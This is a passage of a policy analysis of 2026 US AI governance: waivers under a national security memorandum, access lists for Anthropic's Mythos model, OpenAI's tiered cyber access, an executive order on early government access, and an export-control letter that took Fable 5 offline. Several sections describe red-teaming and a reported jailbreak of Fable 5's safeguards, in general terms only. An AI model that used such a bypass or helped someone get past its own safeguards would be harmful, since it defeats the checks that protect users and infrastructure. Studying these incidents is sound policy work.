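Agency heads can waive section 3(b) for up to a year. The grounds are operational needs, testing, the sharing of threat intelligence and "other mission-critical applications". That last ground could cover almost anything an agency strongly wants to keep. An agency with a waiver must reduce the risks and supervise the work more closely.

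The agency head must personally report each waiver to the President's assistants for national security and for science and technology, but has 30 days to do so, so they may learn of a waiver only after it takes effect. The text doesn't require a report to Congress or the public, whereas § 3252 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it excludes a supplier. Congress may therefore be told that the Pentagon considers a company too dangerous to use, but not that an agency is still using it.

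These waivers apply to the duty to end contracts and do not by themselves lift a supply-chain designation, which rests on a statute and a separate order. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September, so the published rules may not be the only ones.

#### What replaced NSM-25

Section 3(f) repealed Biden's NSM-25 "and associated guidance", including its framework of banned uses and safety practices. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. Trump did not mean to leave agencies without rules, since his memorandum ordered a new governance policy within 90 days. But officials who had needed waivers under Biden to skip a safety practice now need them to keep a supplier whose conduct conflicts with the administration's policy.

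The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but Anthropic objected to surveillance that the law still allows. EPIC, a privacy group, accuses the memorandum of paying lip service to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). On weapons, section 3(a) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its own policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The Pentagon can therefore rewrite some of the rules, which weakens any promise it makes to follow them.

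NSPM-11 also contains a milder answer to supplier vetoes. It criticises "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and directs agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several companies. It also offers those companies help with vetting staff. If an agency can switch suppliers quickly, one supplier's refusal matters much less, and the government has less need to punish that supplier.

### Anthropic's models in use during the ban

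Before the dispute became public, US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report relayed by Adevărul. After the contract talks collapsed, the Pentagon also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker. The six-month phase-out allowed this, but using the models in a war still weakens the claim that Claude was an urgent danger, because sabotage could do the most harm in wartime.

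Anthropic's Mythos model led to a less orderly exception. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the NSA and NASA began deploying it around mid-April, while the White House budget office prepared rules for other agencies to do the same. NASA needed no exemption because Lin had already blocked the government-wide ban. The NSA, however, is part of the Pentagon, where the § 4713 designation still applied. A phase-out would not explain why the NSA started using a new model, and the waivers in NSPM-11 did not exist until June.

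Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because of its particular ability to find and repair software flaws, and that officials were handling it across the whole government. In effect, they treated the model separately from the company that made it because it was so useful. The government gave Lin no evidence explaining why it would collaborate on such work with a supplier it considered an intolerable risk.

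The 180-day period for removing Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems ended on 1 September. On 20 November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", and added that the Pentagon was not using Claude for the things Anthropic refuses to do. This left open whether it was still using Claude for anything else.

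## Company access lists and early government access (April–June 2026)

The public could not buy the Mythos model that the NSA began deploying in April despite the Pentagon's ban. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave the model only to organisations it chose because of the model's hacking ability, though no law required this restriction. OpenAI ran a looser scheme for its own models. On 2 June, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 offered the government a role in choosing early users and access to the models before those users.

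### Who was in Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its scheme Project Glasswing. Its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

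Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

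Members could use Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to test their own systems by attacking them. They were to share what they learned with each other as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

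In April, Anthropic said little about how it had picked the members, other than that their software was important. It explained more on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement doesn't list.

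Choosing members by the harm others would suffer makes more sense than choosing the biggest customers. But Anthropic made the estimates itself, and neither announcement describes a way to appeal. The test also favours companies that write software over those that only run it. A hospital, for example, has to wait for its suppliers to fix the flaws they find.

### The organisations left out

Makers of operational technology, the equipment that controls systems such as pumps and power stations, were among the first to complain. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling 'annoyance' at exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (2026), they argued that Anthropic had concentrated on big technology and finance firms and missed a part of critical infrastructure that hackers often attack. The June expansion added power, water, healthcare and communications organisations,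 which suggests that Anthropic agreed the first list was too narrow.

Banks had to work out for themselves which competitors had the model. S&P Global reported that JPMorgan Chase was the only bank in the first group, but by late May Anthropic referred to "one of our Glasswing partner banks", which suggested there were several. Payment Expert (2026) understood that the first group included no European institution. The Next Web reported that Germany's central bank called on the EU in late April to demand access, because without it European banks could not test their systems against possible attacks using Mythos.

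European politicians objected to depending on a foreign company's decision. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quotes Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, who wanted Europe to stop relying on private companies to understand its vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not attend a hearing at the Parliament on 6 May, citing short notice. By 11 May, OpenAI was negotiating to give the European Commission access to one of its models, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

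Commission officials visited Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May. That weekend the company told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Glasswing. ENISA would be the first EU body to get Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Particle News, a news-summary site and a weak source, reported that Anthropic had told the Europeans it would have to consult the US administration before sharing the model with other governments. Anthropic itself said the June expansion followed "close collaboration" with the US government, among others. The US government therefore probably had some influence over the list before any order gave it a formal role.

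Open-source software is free for anyone to use and modify, and volunteers maintain much of it. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* presented the project as a way to give these maintainers tools that only large security teams had been able to afford. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, was not a member. According to the firm Liverton Security, he pointed out that the first group left out many projects on which the internet depends. He also warned that AI was better at finding bugs than fixing them, so more reports would mean more work for teams that were already short-staffed.

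Parts of the US government were also waiting for access. Anthropic briefed the technology chiefs of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026), and later briefed a House committee. In June, Defense One (2026) reported that several of those chiefs were frustrated that the White House had given them no guidance on adopting the model, which the NSA and NASA had started using two months earlier.

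### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI restricted what its models would do for a user more than which models the user could access. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, anyone could use GPT-5.5, its leading model that spring, but the ordinary version refused many requests about hacking. It refused fewer requests from users who proved their identity and defensive purpose. A small group defending critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refused the fewest requests. In May OpenAI made these access levels part of a wider security initiative called Daybreak.

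OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels with a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses to write a program that exploits the flaw and offers defensive help instead. For a verified defender, it writes the program so that the defender can check whether a repair works, but it still won't run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber will do that for a tester with permission. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

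On 10 August OpenAI reorganised Daybreak into two levels for approved defenders, Blue and Red, both open to individuals as well as organisations. Applicants had to verify their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and limits on use, and sign legal statements about their work. From September, individuals also needed a hardware security key.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced hacking requests that each version completed in an internal test:

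| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

On the most dangerous requests, Blue users got hardly more than the public did. Nearly all of the risk was in Red, so the scheme's safety depended on how well OpenAI vetted Red applicants and monitored them afterwards.

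A freelance researcher could apply to OpenAI, whereas Glasswing was for organisations whose code mattered to millions of people. OpenAI's approach is weaker in one respect, because the public has the same underlying model behind refusals and filters. If someone finds a reliable way past them, as people often have with earlier models, the identity checks no longer matter. Anthropic's approach did not have this problem because outsiders had no access to Mythos Preview.

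The two companies' designs later became more alike, though each company still judged its own applicants. On 6 October Anthropic opened an enlarged Cyber Verification Program with three levels. Security teams could apply to the program, and Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into one of the levels.

### How much the head start achieved

Both companies said that defenders needed a head start. A flaw that defenders find stays open to attack until someone writes a patch and users install it, so the head start works only if this happens before attackers get a comparable model. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. A week later it shortened that wait itself by releasing Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, although it had just written that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist.

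#### Partners' own software

After about six weeks, the members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, published on 22 May. The security company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Anthropic model two versions before.

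Mozilla is the best example of the scheme working because it both found and repaired the flaws. Anthropic didn't say how many flaws the members repaired in total, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the members' software became. It had a fair reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, which would help attackers, but a total would have given attackers very little help.

#### Open-source software

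More is public about open-source projects, which Anthropic scanned itself. By May, the model had flagged 6,202 possible flaws in them as serious. Anthropic and six outside security firms had checked 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the low number of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic withheld the data and asked people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic's own update cites several outside tests in which Mythos Preview came first, but Anthropic chose which tests to cite. Schneier's objection about the data was stronger, and later releases answered part of it.

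Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some had probably patched flaws without announcing it. Others had too much work, and a few had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

The first explanation had run out by autumn. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps of flaws in open-source software gave these totals for 2 November, covering all levels of severity and all Claude models:

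| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---:|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, so it is fairer to compare the patches with the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, fewer than four in ten had a known patch more than five months later. This bound is rough because some of the early reports had no outside review and Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals, as its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.

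The backlog of reported flaws without a known patch grew from at most 1,596 in May to at most 4,458 in November. The security firms had also confirmed thousands of findings that Anthropic had not yet passed on, partly for lack of capacity. Such a collection would be very useful to a spy, so the delay creates a security risk.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, checked the public ledger that accompanies the dashboard. It listed only 202 fixes, though the dashboard showed 421 at the time (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Maintainers had patched 18 of the disclosed flaws before Anthropic reported them.

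The ledger lets outsiders partly check Anthropic's claims. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a code calculated from the details, then releases the details after the disclosure period. Anybody can then recalculate the code to confirm that Anthropic did not rewrite the finding later. The code can't show whether an undisclosed flaw is real or serious, which is most of what Schneier wanted to know.

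#### Who should have had the model

The numbers give decent support for letting organisations with their own programmers search their own code, but much less for a closed list. Once flaws are found faster than they can be repaired, giving the model to more people who only search other people's software would add to the backlog, but giving it to people who can repair their own software would not. Many of those left off the list, such as the makers of control equipment, could repair theirs.

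Much of the repair work didn't require Mythos. Customers of Claude Security, a tool using a publicly available Anthropic model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, fixing their own companies' code without having to wait for volunteers. More money and staff for open-source maintainers might well have protected more people than a longer list of members.

The US government was badly placed to coordinate the work. The obvious agency to do it was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure. According to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026), the administration had cut CISA's budget and staff and proposed further cuts, and CISA still had no confirmed director.

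### Government testers

Some officials had already had early access to models for nearly two years. The Commerce Department's testing body, later called CAISI, announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had since renegotiated those agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

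NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that the public still couldn't use. Developers often gave CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because refusals can hide what a model can do. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed tests on classified systems. Officials outside CAISI could therefore use less restricted versions of a model than any customer could.

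CAISI's agreements provided for testing and research. The announcement mentions no power to delay a release and no duty to publish results. One stated aim is to understand "the state of international AI competition", so the tests also serve the government's interest in staying ahead of rivals. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency or cover every frontier developer. The agreements added in May narrowed the gap in coverage.

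The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government. It tested Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had no plans to release generally. According to Anthropic, the institute found that this was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. Each simulation requires a long series of steps, so completing one is better evidence of danger than solving separate puzzles.

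The British institute had early access to Mythos, while the EU's AI Office did not. One comment in The Parliament Magazine attributed this to experience, calling the AI Office "an unknown quantity". Hurel writes in a commentary for RUSI that AI companies are also reluctant to show models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. If she is right, companies give voluntary access most readily to bodies that can't penalise them. The bodies that may learn more about a model would then have less power to act on a bad result.

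Hurel also warns against expecting too much of pre-release tests. Companies admit that many of their tests use harmless stand-ins for real attacks, and that results vary with the tools used with the model.

### Executive Order 14409

The official text of the order is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Section 2, on defence, required CISA to issue directives and guidance within 30 days to help state and local authorities and "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". Anthropic's 100-million-person test was likely to miss these small organisations. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse was a reasonable response to the backlog, but the order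 provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for it in its 2027 budget.

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up arrangements for early access to models. The Commerce Department, which had been running the existing tests through CAISI, only had to be consulted.

#### Section 3(a): the classified threshold

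Section 3(a) requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring a model's hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology assistant, the CISA director and, where appropriate, Pentagon officials. The wording is slightly unclear about whether the NSA director sets the threshold, applies it to each model or does both, but the most likely reading is both.

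The threshold is based only on cyber ability and would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so developers are not entitled to see why their models met the threshold. This makes planning difficult, because a developer can't tell during training which rules its model will face.

#### Section 3(b): early access and trusted partners

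Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework. It lists three things that developers "would be able to" do, and gives officials no power to require any of them.

First, a developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered, so officials may learn about a model well before it is finished.

Second, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many summaries wrongly say 30 days before public release. The Congressional Research Service describes the window correctly at first but later refers to a review before public release.

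The difference affects who gets access first. Suppose a company plans to give a model to its trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. The order counts back from the partner date, so government access can begin on 1 September, before anyone else outside the company has the model. If the period were mistakenly counted back from the public date, government access would begin on 1 November, a month after the partners had started.

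The government's access is subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, use and insider risk. Covering insider risk is welcome, since an official could steal or misuse an unreleased model as easily as an employee could. But Section 3 does not limit officials to testing. The NSA spies on foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, and the section would not stop it from using the 30 days to look for ways into foreign systems. The section also does not require officials to tell a software maker about a flaw they find.

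Third, developers can "collaborate" with the government to choose the trusted partners. The stated aims are to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't say what happens if the developer and officials disagree about a partner. It also has no membership criteria, no requirement to publish the list and no procedure for organisations that are turned down. Glasswing had most of these gaps too. But when officials help to choose, a refusal could also reflect the government's view of the applicant, which matters more to a company that sells to the government.

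#### Section 3(c): no licensing power

Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws, including export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. Hurel adds that a company which the Pentagon has just labelled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse a voluntary request. Companies also have an incentive to agree, because giving officials early access may help them win government contracts. How freely they take part therefore depends on their other business with the government, which the order does not address.

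#### Section 5(c): no enforceable rights

Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States or its officials. Presidents routinely put this clause in executive orders. It means a developer cannot use the order to make officials finish within 30 days, and an organisation left off a partner list cannot use it to demand reasons.

The clause doesn't prevent lawsuits on other grounds. If officials kept a company off a list to punish it for criticising them, the company could still claim a breach of the First Amendment, as Anthropic was doing in California when Trump signed the order. The company would first have to find out that officials had excluded it and why, which would be hard because the threshold is classified and nobody has to publish the list.

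## The export-control letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline (June 2026)

Executive Order 14409 disclaimed any power to license AI models but left the government's other powers unchanged. On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control law to require a licence before any foreign person could access Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, before any court had decided whether it was lawful.

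### Three days on the market

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), when a Fable 5 user asked about hacking or biology, the system passed the question to another model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacked some of these restrictions.

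Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past Fable's safeguards. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of a model's forbidden abilities. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. It tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or hard to find, and kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and study successful attacks.

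Freifeld reported for Reuters that a person close to Anthropic said the government had also approved the release, though that person had an interest in saying so. If the claim is true, officials changed their minds within three days about an approval that no law required.

The change followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concern with the White House, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

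Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before exporting either model or giving a foreign national anywhere in the world access to it. It threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, but gave no evidence for it.

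### Why Americans lost access too

The letter left US citizens and permanent residents free to use both models, but Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An IP address shows only roughly where a user is, and the letter applied to a French student in Chicago but not to an American on holiday in Paris. Business customers would have had to make the same distinction among their employees. The requirement took effect at once, so Anthropic would have risked penalties by leaving the models on while it built a nationality check.

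*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes in passing that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. American customers who lose a product complain to their own government. Still, the practical explanation is enough to account for the shutdown, and nobody has described how Anthropic could have complied that evening while still serving its American users.

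Allied governments got no exemption, though many were already using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the same administration was loosening controls on chips for China. A week before the order, Trump had told agencies in his NSPM-11 memorandum to make sure no company could cut them off from AI they depended on. As Just Security points out, the government was now making Anthropic cut off America's allies. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

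### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's account. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way past Fable's safeguards that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. The partner was reportedly Amazon, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), which notes that Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. An investor has little reason to invent a flaw in the product of a company it partly owns, so the warning is harder to dismiss than a rival's would be.

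Amazon and five other companies testing Fable had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem, a technique that "essentially consists of asking the model to read a specific codebase" and repair its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable had found a few simple, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Anthropic added that the government had supplied only verbal evidence, and that recalling models over a flaw like this would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

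More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, sided with Anthropic in an open letter on 14 June that asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

Sacks and Anthropic could each be partly right, because Sacks was describing what the bypass might unlock and Anthropic was describing what one demonstration had found. A technique that finds easy bugs in one program may find serious ones in another. Testing this would require trying the bypass on software with serious undiscovered flaws and comparing Fable's results with those of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5. If Fable did no better than GPT-5.5, there would be no good case for singling it out. Matching Mythos 5 would mean that the safeguards had failed at their main job, even if the first demonstration found only easy bugs.

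Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw is also uncertain. Freifeld's source close to the company said the administration had contacted it on Friday, the day of the letter. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had at most a day to respond to a problem it had heard about only verbally. Declining to withdraw a product that quickly isn't the same as refusing to fix it, and Anthropic had built a fix within three weeks.

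### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter arrived. On 18 June, two House members from each party sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether other public models had the same abilities and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted, and who would decide.

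Lutnick eased the restriction on 26 June, the deadline for a reply. A second letter let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence. It also exempted the partners' foreign employees, because otherwise an American bank or power company would have faced a smaller version of Anthropic's problem, having to keep its own foreign engineers away from the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not ease the restriction on Fable 5. Fable 5 was therefore more restricted than Mythos 5 for four more days, even though it had the stronger safeguards. That makes sense if the concern was anonymous users, because Anthropic and the government knew who the Mythos partners were.

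On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The letter, seen by Reuters, recorded Anthropic's commitments to proactively find and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to DW. Anthropic also added a classifier, a filter that recognises dangerous requests. The company claimed that the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Opus 4.8 would answer any requests the classifier blocked.

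Lutnick based the withdrawal on the Bureau of Industry and Security's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. "Now" implies that the risk had fallen, and the classifier is the obvious reason. But a filter for one technique is a modest change if the original danger was a cyber weapon in the hands of Chinese intelligence. Either the danger was smaller than Sacks had suggested, or officials accepted Anthropic's promises about jailbreaks that nobody had found yet. Other developers could not learn from the published terms how good their own safeguards would have to be.

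### The letter's two legal grounds

The Export Administration Regulations let the Bureau notify an individual company by letter that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect on receipt, needs no public consultation and can stay confidential. The Bureau had used such letters against chip makers in 2022, but Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export law to the mere use of an AI model. The public could read the June 2026 letter only because journalists obtained it.

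Lutnick cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, the regulation on military intelligence. Paragraph (b) lets the Bureau require a licence for any item the regulations cover if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach a "military-intelligence end user" in certain countries, such as China, Russia or Venezuela. The Bureau does not have to show that the item was already on a control list.

His other authority was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This provision authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, regardless of who the buyer is.

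Both legal grounds have weaknesses. Section 744.22 allows the government to act by letter, but it concerns particular countries' spies, and the order covered every foreign person. Section 4817 is broad enough for a worldwide control, but the four House members argued that it requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies a technology as emerging. In July the Bureau's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global.

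The government's best answer is that § 744.22 addresses diversion as well as direct sales. Chinese intelligence could open an account through a front company in Dublin, so a ban limited to users in China would be easy to evade. Loveless adds in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology. On that view, it is prudent to stop a dangerous export first and settle the technical merits later. This is a decent argument for a short emergency order, but a weaker one for an order without an end date, especially since the same front company could just as easily recruit an American.

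The Bureau could have put the models on its ordinary control list, where every exporter can see what needs a licence. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had created an entry for closed model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. Mayer Brown suggests the Bureau could still use a temporary category, 0Y521, to publish the technical features that worry it. Developers would then at least know which models were likely to be restricted.

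Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers economic sanctions law as an alternative and finds it a worse fit. The Treasury already uses sanctions to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the sanctions statute forbids controls on "informational materials", and the Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

### A Canadian researcher in San Francisco

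A Canadian citizen who works in San Francisco on a temporary visa is a foreign person under the export regulations. If she became a permanent resident, she would no longer be one, and nothing below would apply to her.

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to her in California counts as an export to Canada. The definition of "release" determines what she may see without a licence.

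If she works for Anthropic and opens the files that contain Mythos 5's weights, she has the model itself, or enough of it to run a copy elsewhere. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export control, and according to Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to them is probably a release. No control on weights was in force until Lutnick's letter imposed one on 12 June, so before then she would probably not have needed a licence for Canada.

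Suppose instead that a colleague shows her the source code, the programs that engineers wrote to train and run the model. The deemed-export rule explicitly mentions source code, so showing it to her is almost certainly a release. It's less clear that Lutnick's letter covered the code, because the letter required a licence for the two models, and much of the code was presumably also used for Anthropic's other models.

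Now suppose she is an ordinary customer at home, asking Fable 5 a question. She gets text back, but the weights stay on the company's servers, and she never sees them or any code. For this to be a deemed export of the model, giving her an answer would have to count as releasing the model.

The answer itself might still be an export. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something, such as equipment for cyberattacks. If Fable gave her working attack code that met this definition, the code would be controlled technology by Rozenshtein's reasoning, and she had undoubtedly received it. A recipe would not be controlled. Whether she needed a licence for the code would depend on the rules for that technology and for Canada.

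If she flew home to Toronto and asked the same question, the deemed-export rule would no longer apply, because it covers releases inside the United States. The government would have to claim that Anthropic was sending the model to Canada, although only her question and the reply crossed the border.

### Whether using a server releases the model

The Bureau's record mostly favours the researcher. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that letting people use software remotely is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on those opinions, which were still on the Bureau's website in June. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau also explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. Even the AI Diffusion Rule left customers abroad free to use closed models through a server. In January 2026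 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau power over remote access.

The government might reply that a chatbot's answers reveal more about it than ordinary software's output does, because a rival can train an imitation on a huge number of them, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this. If enough answers let someone reproduce the model's abilities, perhaps giving access does amount to slowly releasing the model.

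Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a chat with a model to object code, the machine-readable form in which companies ship programs. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes, with difficulty, recover the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, the Review's comparison suggests that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat one either.

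The comparison isn't perfect. Distillation produces a working imitation of a model without recovering the original weights, so it may be a bigger security problem than reverse engineering. But it takes a lot of questions, and the Canadian researcher doesn't copy anything by asking for help with a spreadsheet. The argument would support limits on volume, or action against accounts that behave like data collectors, much better than it supports excluding every foreigner from the first question.

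The safeguards also limit distillation. As long as they work, Opus 4.8 answers the hacking questions sent to Fable, so a rival would learn little about Mythos-level hacking by training a model on Fable's answers. To learn more, it would need a jailbreak that worked reliably over many thousands of requests.

The theory that each dangerous answer is an export raises the same dispute. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter never mentioned outputs or said which controlled items they might help make. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access could be justified only as a precaution, because Fable's filters were too weak to stop the harmful answers. If the filters worked, the government could control only the harmful answers. The legal case for the blanket ban therefore depended on facts about the jailbreak that the government had not published.

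### Publication and free speech

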